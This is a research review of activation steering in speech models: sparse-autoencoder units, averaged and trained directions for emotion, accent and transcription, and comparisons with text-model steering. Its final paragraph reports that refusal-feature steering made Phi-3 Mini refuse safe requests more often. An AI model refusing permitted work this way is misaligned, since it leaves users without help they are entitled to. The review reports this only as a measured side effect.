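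Redundant copies like this seem to be common in speech models. In HuBERT, for example, hundreds of units carry information about the same vowel.

A unit can predict pitch because it responds to something correlated with pitch. Women's voices are higher than men's on average, so a unit for female voices would predict pitch fairly well, but turning it up might mostly change the timbre. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with grammar. A probe that seems to detect nouns and verbs may only have recognised particular words.

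### Information that a model holds but does not use

Probes can also recover a property from layers where it explains little of the activations. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the speech encoder wav2vec 2.0 to identify speakers, and probes could still recover speech sounds from its top layers with some accuracy. But when they did the reverse, predicting the activations from known properties of the speech, information about speech sounds barely helped. Speaker identity accounted for almost everything they could explain in those layers. The researchers did not edit anything, so this doesn't prove that information about speech sounds had no effect on the output.

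*Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared the information encoded in models with the models' output. The researchers used recordings of the same sentences in seven styles, including whispering, laughing and sad speech. Probes on the late layers of four audio encoders identified the style 82% to 85% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Three of the encoders belong to language models that accept audio. When prompted to describe the speaker's tone, these models gave answers that matched the style only 19.7% to 53.7% of the time. One model, Chroma, described "Go to hell!" as angry in all seven styles.

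Some of this gap may come from sorting free descriptions into seven categories, since few people would call a tone "enunciated". But Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, found a similar gap when they asked models to choose between fixed answers. In their most extreme example, DeSTA2.5-Audio answered "statement" for every recording in a test of questions and statements with matching words, even though a probe on a late layer separated the two perfectly.

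Peng and Nuchged then added the average difference between the two classes to the activation at that layer. This moved the answer probabilities in the intended direction in all 18 cases, across four models and several contrasts in intonation and emotion. The information could therefore influence the answer, even though the models had made little use of it. However, at the strengths needed for the models to identify every question, they also labelled some statements as questions.

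### A test across six speech generators

The broadest test in speech generators is *Discovering Interpretable Acoustic Features in Autoregressive Voice-Cloning TTS Models*, published by Anuj Diwan, David Harwath and Eunsol Choi in October 2026. They studied six models that copy a voice from a short recording: Qwen3-TTS, Fish S1-mini, Fish S2 Pro, Higgs TTS 2, Higgs TTS 3 and CosyVoice 2. For each model, they trained a TopK dictionary on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the backbone, with 96 units active per token. In Qwen3-TTS, they also steered at a layer close to the output.

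Automatic tools measured the pitch, loudness, noise, timing and voice quality of about 218,000 recordings, along with perceived gender, emotion and accent. Most measurements gave two properties, such as high pitch and low pitch, for a total of 55. For each property, the researchers trained a classifier on the two units whose average strength differed most between recordings with and without it, and scored it as

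normalised F1 = (F1 − F1 of always answering yes) / (1 − F1 of always answering yes)

If half the recordings have the property, always answering yes gives an F1 of 0.67, so an F1 of 0.80 becomes a normalised score of 0.40.

They then steered with the same two units, using 100 pairs of a reference recording and a new text. At each generated token, they added

λ(1 − t/T)(σ₁s₁d₁ + σ₂s₂d₂)

to the activation. Here d is a unit's direction, σ is the standard deviation of its nonzero strengths, and s is +1 or −1, depending on whether the unit was stronger or weaker in recordings with the property. The main tests used λ = 1. The fraction t/T is the share of the expected length that the model has already generated, so the edit fades to nothing by the expected end of the sentence.

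Diwan and colleagues measured the median change in the target property and divided it by the range covering the middle 90% of its values in real speech. They measured off-target changes the same way but left out properties that normally vary with the target, so that changes related to pitch, for example, would not count as damage when pitch was edited.

### What moved and what did not

The results for Qwen3-TTS show why predicting and steering need separate tests:

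| Property | Prediction from two units | Effect of editing the same units |
|---|---|---|
| Loudness and pitch | Strong | Large |
| Perceived gender | Strong | Small |
| Duration | Strong | Almost none |
| Accent | Much better with all units | Mostly small |
| Speaking rate | Much better with all units | Mixed results for timing |
| Spectral centroid (brightness), near-output layer | Weak | Clear increase |

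Edits for noise, voice quality and several spectral properties also worked well. Emotion scores mostly changed little, but arousal (how excited a voice sounds) changed more than happiness or sadness did. This makes sense because excited speech tends to be louder and higher-pitched.

The small effect on gender is surprising, because a single unit greatly changed perceived gender in CosyVoice 3. The results may differ because Koriagin and colleagues also edited the reference recording's tokens, while Diwan and colleagues edited only newly generated ones. The measure also matters. A gender classifier usually gives a probability close to 0 or 1, so the median can stay near zero unless about half the voices switch.

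Duration is the clearest case of a property that units predict but do not control, though the prediction may be partly an artefact. Diwan and colleagues summarised each recording by the highest strength that each unit reached. A longer recording gives a unit more chances to reach a high value, so a unit could predict duration even if the model does not use it to plan the length of a sentence. The fading edit also makes duration harder to change. If an edit slows the speech, the sentence runs past its expected end, and the rest of it is not edited.

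Spectral centroid is the opposite case. Two units in the near-output layer predicted it poorly, but editing them made the speech brighter. The units might respond to bright sounds that occur in almost every recording, such as "s". Their highest strength would then be a poor predictor of a recording's overall brightness, but raising them throughout a sentence could still brighten it. Diwan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

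### How weak the relationship is

Across the 55 properties, the rank correlation between how well a property was predicted and how easily it was steered was 0.20 at layer 19 of Qwen3-TTS and 0.22 at layer 26. It was −0.07 in Fish S1-mini and 0.00 in Fish S2 Pro. A value of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical.

With only 55 properties, a correlation below about 0.27 could easily be due to chance, so even the Qwen3-TTS values may not differ from zero. The properties also overlap, since high and low pitch come from the same measurement. A moderate relationship could still exist, because noisy measurements tend to push a correlation towards zero. However, a high prediction score is not enough to identify a property that two units can control.

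This correlation compares properties such as pitch and accent, so it doesn't show whether the units that best predict pitch are also the best ones for changing it. Pitch may be easier to change than accent, whichever units someone edits.

### How other directions compared

Diwan and colleagues repeated the steering test with random directions, a supervised averaged direction, and principal components, which are the directions along which activations vary most. In Qwen3-TTS and the Fish models, SAE units changed their targets about as much as the principal components and the averaged direction did. The averaged direction caused the least off-target change, followed by the SAE units. The units damaged the words and predicted naturalness less than the principal components did, but the averaged direction preserved naturalness even better.

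Geometry explains why the random directions could predict many properties but barely change them. Together, 4,096 random directions preserve almost all the information in an activation of 1,024 numbers. But a single random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.03 with any given direction in that space, and even the best of 4,096 would reach about 0.1. Pushing along two of them therefore mostly moves the activation in directions unrelated to the property.

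Steering had a smaller average effect in two other models, Higgs TTS 2 and CosyVoice 2. In Higgs TTS 2, SAE units changed loudness and formants (the resonances of the vocal tract) but had little effect on pitch. Principal components and the averaged direction changed pitch more at the same layer, so the choice of layer was not the main reason for the SAE units' weak effect on pitch.

In Higgs TTS 3, steering with SAE units severely damaged the speech, and the software could not measure the target property for four of the 55 edits. The cause may be the dictionary, whose training deteriorated; Diwan and colleagues used a copy saved at step 42,000 of 100,000. They also used the same λ as in the other models, which could have been too strong for this one. The failure is a reason not to assume that one recipe works for every model, but it is weak evidence about whether Higgs TTS 3 contains controllable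 units.

### Units with tested names but no tested effects

Diwan and colleagues also looked for units in Qwen3-TTS that respond to properties outside their list. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote a label for each unit after comparing clips that activated it with clips that did not. To count as validated, a unit had to pass three tests:

- Gemini could pick out the one clip that did not activate the unit from a set of 11, in at least three of five attempts.
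- The label correctly sorted at least 75% of new clips.
- Labels written again, from the same clips and from different ones, described a similar property.

Of the first 500 SAE units, 92 passed, compared with 17 random directions and one principal component. Searching the rest of the 3,583 eligible units brought the total to 684. These units respond to types of voice, accents, laughter, shouting, coughs, background music and reverberation, among other things.

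Human listeners gave the labels weaker support. They agreed with the label's sorting of clips 64.4% of the time for 50 validated units, compared with 51.0% for 50 units that failed the automatic tests. Guessing would give 50%. The tests therefore identify better labels, but many of those labels are still unreliable.

Only the labels of the 684 units have been validated. Diwan and colleagues report no steering tests for these units as a group, so no one knows how many would produce the sound they are named after. They also did not steer 21 properties that people had labelled, because judging the results would have required new ratings from listeners. One of these properties was whispering, which two SAE units predicted well in all six models.

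### When anger and surprise come out as happiness

In October 2026, Kuli found a similar gap in the full-duplex model Moshi, using directions computed from average activations instead of SAE units. Kuli fed Moshi recordings of ten English speakers as if the model had produced them, then averaged the activations near the end of each recording. Subtracting the average for neutral speech from the average for each emotion gave one direction each for anger, happiness, sadness and surprise.

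Probes trained on Moshi's activations can distinguish anger, happiness and surprise. On speakers absent from the probes' training data, accuracy at the best layer was 92.5% for anger against surprise and 76.7% for anger against happiness, where chance is 50%. For all three emotions together, accuracy was 68.3%, about twice the chance rate.

Kuli then added each direction at three layers while Moshi spoke 720 emotionally neutral sentences. The table shows average probabilities from an emotion classifier:

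| Steered towards | Requested emotion | Strongest other emotion | Real recordings of the requested emotion | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.177 | 0.328 (happiness) | 0.717 | 32.2% |
| Happiness | 0.481 | 0.276 (surprise) | 0.633 | 61.8% |
| Sadness | 0.650 | 0.037 (happiness) | 0.448 | 51.4% |
| Surprise | 0.136 | 0.463 (happiness) | 0.458 | 71.5% |

Steering towards anger or surprise mostly produced speech that the classifier labelled as happy. The same happened when Moshi generated its own words in conversation, though most of those clips were too short to score. Every emotional edit also made the words less accurate than in unsteered speech, which already had a word error rate of 24.3%, partly because Kuli used a compressed version of the model.

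Steering Moshi toward sadness clearly worked, but Moshi may not have sounded sadder than the human speakers, even though its steered speech scored higher than the real sad recordings in the table. Kuli left out steered clips with less than 1.5 seconds of voiced sound but did not apply this rule to those recordings. Another set of real sad recordings, chosen with the rule, scored 0.720.

As a control, Kuli added four random directions of the same size. The average probability of happiness stayed between 0.159 and 0.237, close to the unsteered 0.181, and the word error rate ranged from 21.3% to 28.7%. General disruption therefore doesn't explain why speech steered towards anger sounded happy.

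### Why the directions overlap

A likely cause is that the directions for anger, happiness and surprise are very similar. In simplified form, the directions for anger and happiness are

v(anger) = s + a and v(happiness) = s + h

where s is what the two emotions share, and a and h are what distinguishes them. A probe trained to separate anger from happiness can ignore s and rely on the difference between a and h. Steering with v(anger) adds s as well. At layer 24, the cosine between the two directions was 0.69. If a and h are equally long and at right angles to each other and to s, this means that s makes up 69% of each direction's squared length.

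Kuli also built emotion directions from five speakers and compared them with directions from the other five. The two anger directions had a cosine of 0.65, while anger and surprise had 0.60. The two happiness directions had a cosine of 0.60, while happiness and surprise had 0.59. For anger and happiness, changing the speakers therefore altered the direction almost as much as changing both the speakers and the emotion. Sadness was much more distinct, as the cosine between its two directions was 0.58 higher than its cosine with the closest other emotion.

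Directions built from the same ten speakers looked more alike. Kuli attributes about a third of that similarity to shared speaker identity. Some of it may instead come from the subtraction, because these directions also share a neutral average, and any quirks in that average appear in all of them.

Wang, Bailey and Dang (2026) also found emotion mixed with speaker identity in CosyVoice 2 (*A Geometric Perspective on Composable Emotion Steering in Text-to-Speech Models*). For familiar speakers, probes identified emotion more accurately in the acoustic model than in the backbone (89% against 80%), but for new speakers they were less accurate in the acoustic model (62% against 71%). On one dataset, steering raised the target emotion's probability by similar amounts in both places, but speaker similarity fell from 0.871 to 0.807 in the acoustic model and stayed at 0.870 in the backbone. Choosing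 where to edit by probe accuracy on familiar speakers would therefore have favoured the acoustic model, the worse location.

### Removing what the emotions share

To separate the emotions, Kuli estimated the shared direction as the leading principal component of the four emotion directions. Kuli then removed some or all of it, restored each direction to its original size, and steered 240 sentences. The results for anger were:

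| Shared component removed | Anger | Strongest other emotion | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.184 | 0.334 (happiness) | 32.2% |
| Half | 0.288 | 0.162 (happiness) | 22.6% |
| Three-quarters | 0.119 | 0.081 (happiness) | 15.3% |
| All | 0.016 | 0.040 (happiness) | 23.0% |

When Kuli removed half of the shared component, anger became the stronger of the two emotions and WER fell slightly below the unsteered level. Removing all of it almost eliminated the effect, so the shared component also helps make the speech sound angry. Sadness hardly changed at any setting, as expected, because its direction contains little of the shared component. Surprise got worse, falling from 0.139 to 0.044 with half removed and to 0.031 with all of it removed.

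The problem with anger comes partly from Moshi's speech tokens rather than the direction. When Kuli converted real angry recordings to these tokens and back to sound, their anger score fell from 0.791 to 0.315. Editing the backbone cannot easily produce anger that the tokens do not preserve. Surprise kept 77% of its score in the same test, so the tokens explain little of the failure with surprise.

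These results come from one model, and emotion2vec supplied all the scores. Human listeners might hear some of the "happy" clips as agitated or strange.

### Whether better edits would close the gap

These failures may be due to poor edits rather than a lack of units that control the property. Researchers may have chosen the wrong units, edited too few of them, or used the wrong layer or edit strength. The experiments rule out some of these explanations for some properties, but none in general.

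Diwan and colleagues selected units by the difference in their average strength. Their results show that this rule is unreliable, but the dictionaries may still contain better units. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech*, changing the selection rule made a clear difference to anger scores. Studies of text models also suggest that the selection method matters. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that the best direction for a probe was not the best for steering, and *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) improved steering by limiting probes to directions that affect the output.

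Using trial edits as well as probes, Koriagin and colleagues found a unit in layer 20 of CosyVoice 3 that produced laughter. Their probes separated laughter from neutral speech perfectly from layer 8 onward, but the unit with the largest probe weight at each layer, tested alone, had an AUROC of 0.929 at layer 16 and only 0.695 at layer 20. An editor relying on these single-unit scores would probably have avoided layer 20. The probes used only the last token of each recording, so they could have missed a unit that is active earlier in a laugh.

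Peng and Nuchged used the model's gradients to estimate each unit's influence on the answer, and chose units by that estimate. Between 33 and 102 units accounted for 95% of the estimated influence. With these units edited, the models recognised at least 99% of target-class recordings in 17 of 18 cases. For questions in DeSTA2.5-Audio, this share rose from 3% to 100%. The edits also biased the models towards one answer. The models were choosing between two words, which is much simpler than generating natural speech.

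Two units may well be too few to control accent, and they also predicted it poorly, so accent is not a good example of prediction without control in this study. The number needed may also depend on the property, as it did for emotions in IndexTTS2. Two units were enough to predict duration and perceived gender but not to change them much. Adding more units might help, but Diwan and colleagues did not test this.

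Moving from layer 19 to layer 26 of Qwen3-TTS barely changed the correlation between how well a unit predicts a property and how well it steers it, so the weak relationship is not limited to one layer. But Verdini and colleagues found tempo easiest to change in the middle of the network, and both of these layers come later, so a poor choice of layer could explain the mixed results for timing. This explains the pitch results in Higgs TTS 2 less convincingly, because other directions worked at the same layer.

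Diwan and colleagues varied the edit strength λ from 0.5 to 1.25 for nine properties, including duration and gender. On average, stronger edits with SAE units changed the target more but also caused more off-target change. The range is narrow, and they did not test accent or emotion at other strengths, so a stronger or longer-lasting edit might still work for those properties. In Moshi, a stronger edit is unlikely to turn happiness into anger, because it would also amplify the component that the two emotions' directions share. Kuli found in preliminary tests that stronger edits damaged the words faster than they improved the emotion. Removing half of the shared component helped at the same strength and layers, so the direction itself was part of the problem for anger.

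A more direct test would keep the property fixed and vary the unit. Researchers could take several hundred units from one dictionary, measure how well each predicts pitch, then apply an edit of the same size to each and measure the change in pitch. Repeating this for laughter and whispering, with listeners judging the output, would show whether prediction scores can at least narrow down which units are worth testing with edits.

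## Steering speech models with averaged directions

An averaged direction takes far less preparation than a set of units, because it doesn't require training a dictionary, naming its entries or choosing among them. Aparin and colleagues compared the two methods directly and found averaged directions much less effective than units at reducing Whisper's invented transcripts. In a direct comparison on IndexTTS2, the two methods steered emotion about equally well. Researchers have also used averaged directions, and vectors trained for the same purpose, on tasks that nobody has tried with units.

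### Emotion in the acoustic model

In *EmoSteer-TTS* (2025), Xie, Yang and colleagues steered F5-TTS and E2-TTS, two generators that have no backbone and produce the whole spectrogram by flow matching. They also steered the acoustic model of CosyVoice 2. They built one vector per emotion and layer as follows:

1. They had the model read random sentences with neutral and with emotional reference recordings, adjusted the recorded activations to a common length, and subtracted the neutral average from the emotional one. This gave a separate difference for each position in the sequence.
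2. They added one position's difference throughout a neutral example, generated speech, and used the classifier emotion2vec to score the target emotion. They repeated this for every position.
3. They kept the 200 positions with the highest scores and took a weighted average of their differences.

The edit adds this vector, v, and then restores the activation's original length:

x′ = (x + αv) × ‖x‖ / ‖x + αv‖

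The method trains no weights, but the search takes hundreds of trial generations per emotion. The search selects positions in time, not parts of the vector, so the result is still one dense direction that doesn't separate pitch from loudness.

At a strength of 2, the edit raised F5-TTS's similarity to real emotional speech from 0.07 to 0.29. Its word error rate rose from 2.14% to 2.79%, and its speaker similarity fell from 0.66 to 0.64. Speaker similarity fell more in E2-TTS, from 0.64 to 0.59. Xie and colleagues report that a strength of 3 can make speech unintelligible.

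In CosyVoice 2, steering scored only slightly higher on emotion similarity than the model's own written emotion instructions (0.26 against 0.23). The instructions gave a slightly lower WER (2.71% against 2.83%) and preserved the voice better (0.69 against 0.65).

Emotion2vec also helped filter the 6,900 recordings used to compute the vectors, so the same model influenced the examples, the choice of positions and the score. A second model, SenseVoice, gave similar scores, which makes it less likely that the scores merely reflect emotion2vec's mistakes. But the main results don't include a comparison with a random direction of the same size.

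Xie and colleagues also removed emotions, with the edit

x′ = x − β(v · x)v

where v has length 1. Setting β to 1 would remove the activation's component along v. They used 2.5, which leaves −1.5 times the original component before rescaling. The edit therefore pushes the speech past the zero point in the opposite direction, and pushes harder when the original component is larger. Listeners may hear this as neutral, but it is not erasure in the strict sense.

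### Backbone or acoustic model

Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoEmo*, tested whether the backbone or the acoustic model of CosyVoice 2 produces emotion by giving one an emotional reference recording and the other a neutral one. When only the backbone received the emotional recording, the loudness contours for different emotions had an average agreement of 0.31, where 1 means identical. When only the acoustic model received it, agreement was 0.74, so the emotions sounded much more alike. Pitch followed the same pattern. The test covered only pitch, loudness and speaking rate, so it would miss emotion that the acoustic model conveys through a harsh or breathy voice.

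They then built averaged directions from roughly 10,000 recordings, pairing emotional and neutral speech by the same speaker and, where possible, with the same words. They added these directions to the output of the attention step in layers 14 and 17 of the backbone. To mix emotions, they used a weighted sum:

v(mixed) = p(happy) v(happy) + p(sad) v(sad) + …

The weights came from people's labels of real recordings. If two of three raters heard happiness and one heard sadness, the weights were 2/3 and 1/3. Wang and colleagues then checked whether an emotion classifier ranked the emotions in the edited speech in the same order as the raters had.

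They also reproduced the *EmoSteer-TTS* method in the same model. These are the results for 772 recordings from CREMA-D, a collection of acted speech:

| Edit to CosyVoice 2 | Target emotion probability | Rank correlation with raters | Speaker similarity | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.065 | – | 0.871 | 1.07% |
| Written instruction naming the emotions | 0.200 | 0.111 | 0.853 | 0.22% |
| Acoustic model, strength 2 | 0.160 | 0.193 | 0.807 | 0.79% |
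| Backbone, strength 5 | 0.149 | 0.209 | 0.870 | 0.78% |
| Both, strength 1.5 | 0.198 | 0.178 | 0.832 | 1.32% |
| Both, strength 2.5 | 0.152 | 0.143 | 0.770 | 6.54% |

Editing the backbone produced about as much emotion as editing the acoustic model, with almost no loss of speaker similarity. This is good evidence for editing the backbone when a model has one. Editing both parts preserved the voice less well, but Wang and colleagues used the same strength in each and did not try a strong edit to the backbone with a weak one to the acoustic model.

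Steering gives only weak control over mixtures of emotions, since a correlation of 0.209 leaves most of the ranking unexplained. Asking CosyVoice 2 for exact percentages of each emotion did worse, with a correlation of 0.104. In IndexTTS2, steering barely beat the model's built-in emotion controls (0.240 against 0.236), though it preserved the voice slightly better.

Combining steering with instructions raised the correlation in CosyVoice 2 to 0.319, but listeners' naturalness rating fell from 4.11 to 3.00, and from 3.88 to 2.54 on a second dataset. Wang and colleagues write that the combination generally does not degrade quality, which fits their results for IndexTTS2 much better than those for CosyVoice 2.

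Steering had a clearer advantage when the words contradicted the emotion. On the sentences with the greatest conflict, the target emotion's probability was 0.504 with steering, 0.436 with an instruction and 0.197 for unedited speech. When words and emotion mostly agreed, the instruction did slightly better. The instruction also cut WER on the conflicting sentences from 9.18% to 4.01%, while steering lowered it only to 8.74%. No listeners judged whether any of this speech conveyed the intended emotions.

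### Training the emotion edit

Averaging is not the only way to get a direction. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *EmoShift*, trained the edit on emotional recordings while leaving the first CosyVoice unchanged. They learned a matrix W for each emotion and applied

x′ = x + 0.001 α xW

The shift, xW, depends on the current activation, so the method learns a rule for producing vectors rather than one fixed vector. This makes it more flexible than an averaged direction but harder to inspect. The five matrices contain 10 million numbers in total.

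| Version | Emotion recognised | WER | Speaker similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice with an emotion instruction | 69.7% | 7.4% | 82.2 |
| With the trained edit, α = 1 | 74.3% | 7.9% | 82.4 |
| With the trained edit, α = 3 | 75.9% | 11.6% | 81.5 |
| All weights fine-tuned, no edit | 69.7% | 8.8% | 92.1 |

Raising the strength from 1 to 3 increased average emotion recognition by 1.7 points but also raised WER by 3.7 points, which is not worthwhile for most uses. The effect also varied by emotion. Sadness and surprise became easier to recognise at the higher strength, but happiness fell from 65.5% to 61.6%, the same as without the edit.

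Ten listeners rated emotional expression at 3.96 out of 5 with the edit at its normal strength and 3.67 without it. Zhou and colleagues tested new sentences by the ten speakers in the training data, so the results don't show how well the edit works for new voices. They also didn't compare the edit with an averaged direction, so the results don't show what the training added.

### Neutralising an accent

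Accent suits a dense direction because the information is spread across many units. In Qwen3-TTS, editing two units had mostly small effects on accent. In *Activation Steering for Accent-Neutralized Zero-Shot Text-To-Speech*, Yang and Hansen (2026) changed accent substantially in the same family of models with one averaged direction, although they used a different layer and edited every new token at full strength.

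One study generated English speech from reference recordings of four Mandarin speakers and four American speakers, all reading sentences from the same set. Subtracting the average activation for the American speakers from the average for the Mandarin speakers gave a direction for the accent. The study then subtracted this direction from the activation at each generated token and rescaled the result to the activation's original length.

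In the larger of two models, editing layer 15 raised the share of clips that a classifier labelled American from 1.1% to 88.7%. Word error rate fell from 3.40% to 2.24%, perhaps because less accented speech is easier to recognise. Speaker similarity fell from 0.84 to 0.76. In the smaller model, the American share reached 97.3%, but speaker similarity fell further, from 0.85 to 0.73.

The classifier was trained on the same two collections that supplied the speakers for the direction, so it may have responded partly to familiar voices. On a separate collection of Mandarin speakers, it labelled 48.9% of the edited clips American, up from none before editing. WER on this collection fell from 56.4% to 32.4%, but the share of clips the model finished without errors dropped from 97% to 92%. Thirteen listeners also heard clearly less accent after editing, and they rated the voice's similarity to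 the reference above 4.1 out of 5.

With only four Mandarin speakers and four American ones, the direction can include differences between their individual voices. To reduce this effect, Yang and Hansen randomly altered the pitch, resonances and tone of about 70% of the reference recordings before computing the averages. With 4,000 generated samples, this raised speaker similarity only from 0.75 to 0.76 and cut the American share from 93.4% to 88.7%. With 40 samples, similarity rose from 0.70 to 0.73 and the American share stayed above 93%. An averaged direction can therefore work with very little data, although more data helped preserve the voice.

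Yang and Hansen also tested how much of the remaining loss came from the similarity measure, which responds to accent. They estimated the directions that carry accent in the speaker embeddings and removed them before comparing voices. The loss shrank by about a quarter, from 0.08 to 0.06 on one network and from 0.18 to 0.13 on another. The voice still changed, but a speaker-verification test on the corrected embeddings accepted at least 95% of the larger model's edited clips as the same person.

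### Training vectors on transcripts

Averaging is hard to apply to speech recognition because a recording has no natural counterpart that differs only in being easier to transcribe. In *SALSA*, Yegorova, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026) therefore trained the vectors directly to make the correct transcript more likely, keeping the models' weights fixed. They added one vector to each layer of the speech encoder in two language models that accept speech, then rescaled the activation to its original length.

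The table gives error rates before training and after training on 2,000 recordings:

| Speech | Qwen2-Audio before | After | Granite-Speech before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children, OGI | 20.5% | 12.1% | 28.1% | 12.3% |
| Children, RSR | 28.6% | 15.8% | 27.9% | 14.5% |
| Children, MyST | 30.5% | 38.7% | 27.1% | 24.1% |
| Mixed Mandarin and English, SEAME | 88.5% | 47.0% | 88.0% | 87.4% |
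| Russian | 87.5% | 24.7% | Not reported | Not reported |

Several of these gains are far larger than the improvements in emotion, and some needed little data. With 200 Russian recordings, Qwen2-Audio's WER had already fallen to 28.3%.

Steering sometimes failed. On MyST, a collection of children's conversations with a virtual science tutor, 500 recordings lowered Qwen2-Audio's WER to 24.9%, but 2,000 raised it to 38.7%. Yegorova and colleagues suggest that one shared set of vectors cannot suit such varied speakers. That may be right, but Granite-Speech did not get worse on the same data, so the model or the training must also matter. Granite-Speech barely improved on mixed Mandarin and English, perhaps because its encoder had not been trained to transcribe Mandarin.

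In a test on RSR, editing Qwen2-Audio's encoder worked much better than editing its language model, and editing both was no better than editing the encoder alone. The later encoder layers usually mattered most. For Twi, a Ghanaian language missing from the models' training data, editing the earlier layers worked better, but the word error rate still fell only from 108% to 88% with 200 recordings.

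### Steering towards a task, and whether to edit the audio

A language model that accepts speech can transcribe, translate or describe it, depending on the instruction. In *Steering Speech-Language Models*, Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that represents the task. They paired the same recordings with instructions to transcribe and instructions to do something else, then took the difference between the average activations at the last prompt token under the two kinds of instruction. Because the recordings were identical, differences between speakers and words should cancel out. They used 300 recordings for transcription and added the direction at one layer.

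The average WER of Qwen2-Audio on LibriSpeech, a set of audiobook readings, was:

| Direction added | Without an instruction | With an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 239.9% | 4.18% |
| Random, same size | 196.7% | 4.31% |
| Transcription | 8.35% | 3.75% |

The random control makes this result unusually clear, because only the transcription direction made the model transcribe. But a plain instruction worked better than the direction alone, so the practical gain is the smaller improvement from adding the direction to the instruction. Combining them also reduced the standard deviation across three wordings of the instruction from 0.49 points to 0.18 or 0.19. For emotion recognition, the combination raised Qwen2-Audio's accuracy from 70.0% to 74.2% and Phi-4-Multimodal's from 44.0% to 45.8%.

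Baroudi and colleagues had worried that editing the positions that hold the recording could blur the sound. In the test without an instruction, leaving those positions alone gave a WER of 14.90%, while editing every position gave 8.35%. One likely reason why the sound survived is that the edit adds the same vector everywhere:

(x₁ + αv) − (x₂ + αv) = x₁ − x₂

Adding the same vector at every position leaves the differences between moments of the recording unchanged at the edited layer. Later layers depend on these differences to tell one sound from another. Too large a vector could still push all the positions into a range that the later layers handle badly.

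This and the success of encoder edits in *SALSA* suggest that editing audio positions is safe, and often useful, for improving transcripts. It is less certain whether the advantage holds once the model has an instruction, or whether the text-only edit was tested at its best layer and strength.

Choosing which positions to edit is harder in a generator because the audio positions include the recording of the voice to copy. The published code for *EmoSteer-TTS* adds the vector only at the positions of this reference recording, Yang and Hansen edited only new tokens, and Koriagin and colleagues used their units to edit both. Testing all three options with the same vector and model would show which best preserves the voice.

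### What a direction hides

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* argues that an averaged direction captures one overall shift and cannot be adjusted part by part. In practice, two sets of examples rarely differ in only one way. *AutoLexSteer* (2026), a study of text models, lists length, grammar, shared words and answer format among the differences that can end up in a direction by accident.

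Trained vectors have the same weakness. Baroudi and colleagues noticed that models often wrote Russian or Arabic speech in Latin letters while keeping its meaning. A vector that mainly switched the output from Latin letters to Cyrillic would therefore also cut the Russian error rate sharply. Yegorova and colleagues think their vectors work by bringing the encoder's output closer to the language model's expected input, but the error rate alone doesn't show how much of the gain comes from recognizing the words better.

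Researchers have repaired some directions without using units, usually after noticing a fault in the output. Verdini and colleagues tried to subtract pitch and emotion from a direction based on speech produced with instructions to be fast or slow, but this affected voice quality, so they switched to cleaner examples. Baroudi and colleagues added a second direction for the alphabet, computed by having the model translate 30 written sentences. This cut Phi-4-Multimodal's character error rate in Russian from 91.4% to 62.2% but raised it slightly in Arabic, from 100.6% to 102.4%.

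These repairs work only for ingredients that someone has heard or suspected. A dictionary of named units could, in principle, reveal the others.

### Has anyone used units to repair a direction?

In text models, yes. *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (2025) uses written explanations of SAE units to identify the irrelevant parts of an averaged direction and to find relevant units that it lacks. The corrected direction is

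v′ = α₁v − α₂n + α₃u

where n combines the irrelevant units, u combines the missing ones, and the three strengths control how much of each to use.

A limited search found no use of the same procedure in a speech model. Speech researchers have compared units with averaged directions as competing methods, but they have not tested the claim that units make a bad direction easier to diagnose and fix.

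Removing unwanted components from an averaged direction may also be harder with speech. The labels for audio units in CosyVoice 3 were only slightly better than chance on average, so a researcher could easily remove the wrong units. The unwanted component could also lie in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Some components are both unwanted and necessary, like the one that anger shared with happiness in Moshi.

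Accent in Qwen3-TTS would make a good first test. Steering with its averaged direction is known to reduce speaker similarity, and researchers already have a dictionary for the model with hundreds of validated labels, including some for types of voice. They could recompute the accent direction at the dictionary's layer, subtract the units that describe voices, and measure whether speaker similarity recovers while the accent stays neutral. As a control, they could subtract random units of the same total size. The method would also have to work better than Yang and Hansen's simpler remedy of altering the voices in the examples, which needs no dictionary.

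## How steering speech models compares with steering language models

Researchers tried most steering methods on text models before applying them to speech, and the text studies include more comparisons with simple alternatives such as prompting. Researchers in both fields have found that strong edits damage the output, and that a unit with a clear label may have little control over the property it is named after. Other differences between the fields are less certain, because each uses its own models and measures, and researchers rarely, if ever, test the same edit on a text model and a comparable speech model.

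### From activation addition to Golden Gate Claude

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced activation addition, which subtracts a text model's activations on one prompt from those on a contrasting prompt, then adds the difference while the model generates text. Their tests included controlling sentiment and toxicity. The averaged directions now common in speech research extend this idea from pairs of prompts to large sets of examples.

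In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (May 2024) trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. Their largest dictionary had about 34 million units, roughly 2,000 times as many as the dictionaries for CosyVoice 3, although about 65% of its units were dead. One unit responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. Turning it up made the model talk about the bridge, and Anthropic put the edited model online for 24 hours as Golden Gate Claude.

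This was a striking effect from a single unit, as with the laughter unit in CosyVoice 3, but it did not show what else had changed. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) tested this with 29 units related to social bias and politics. Steering at strengths between −5 and 5 had little effect on accuracy in a test of general knowledge. Beyond that range, accuracy fell sharply, and the limits were about the same for all 29 units.

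Some units had useful effects within the safe range. Raising one for "multiple perspectives and balance" from 0 to 5 reduced measured age bias by 17% without lowering accuracy. Others had side effects that were unexpected given their labels. Raising a unit that responds to discussions of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. A unit for anti-abortion views increased the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a unit for immigration itself changed it by only 3.9%. Similarly, the anger direction in the speech model Moshi mostly made speech sound happy.

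*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found similar side effects in the text model Phi-3 Mini. Steering it with refusal features also made it refuse safe requests more often and lowered its scores on tests of factual knowledge and reasoning.

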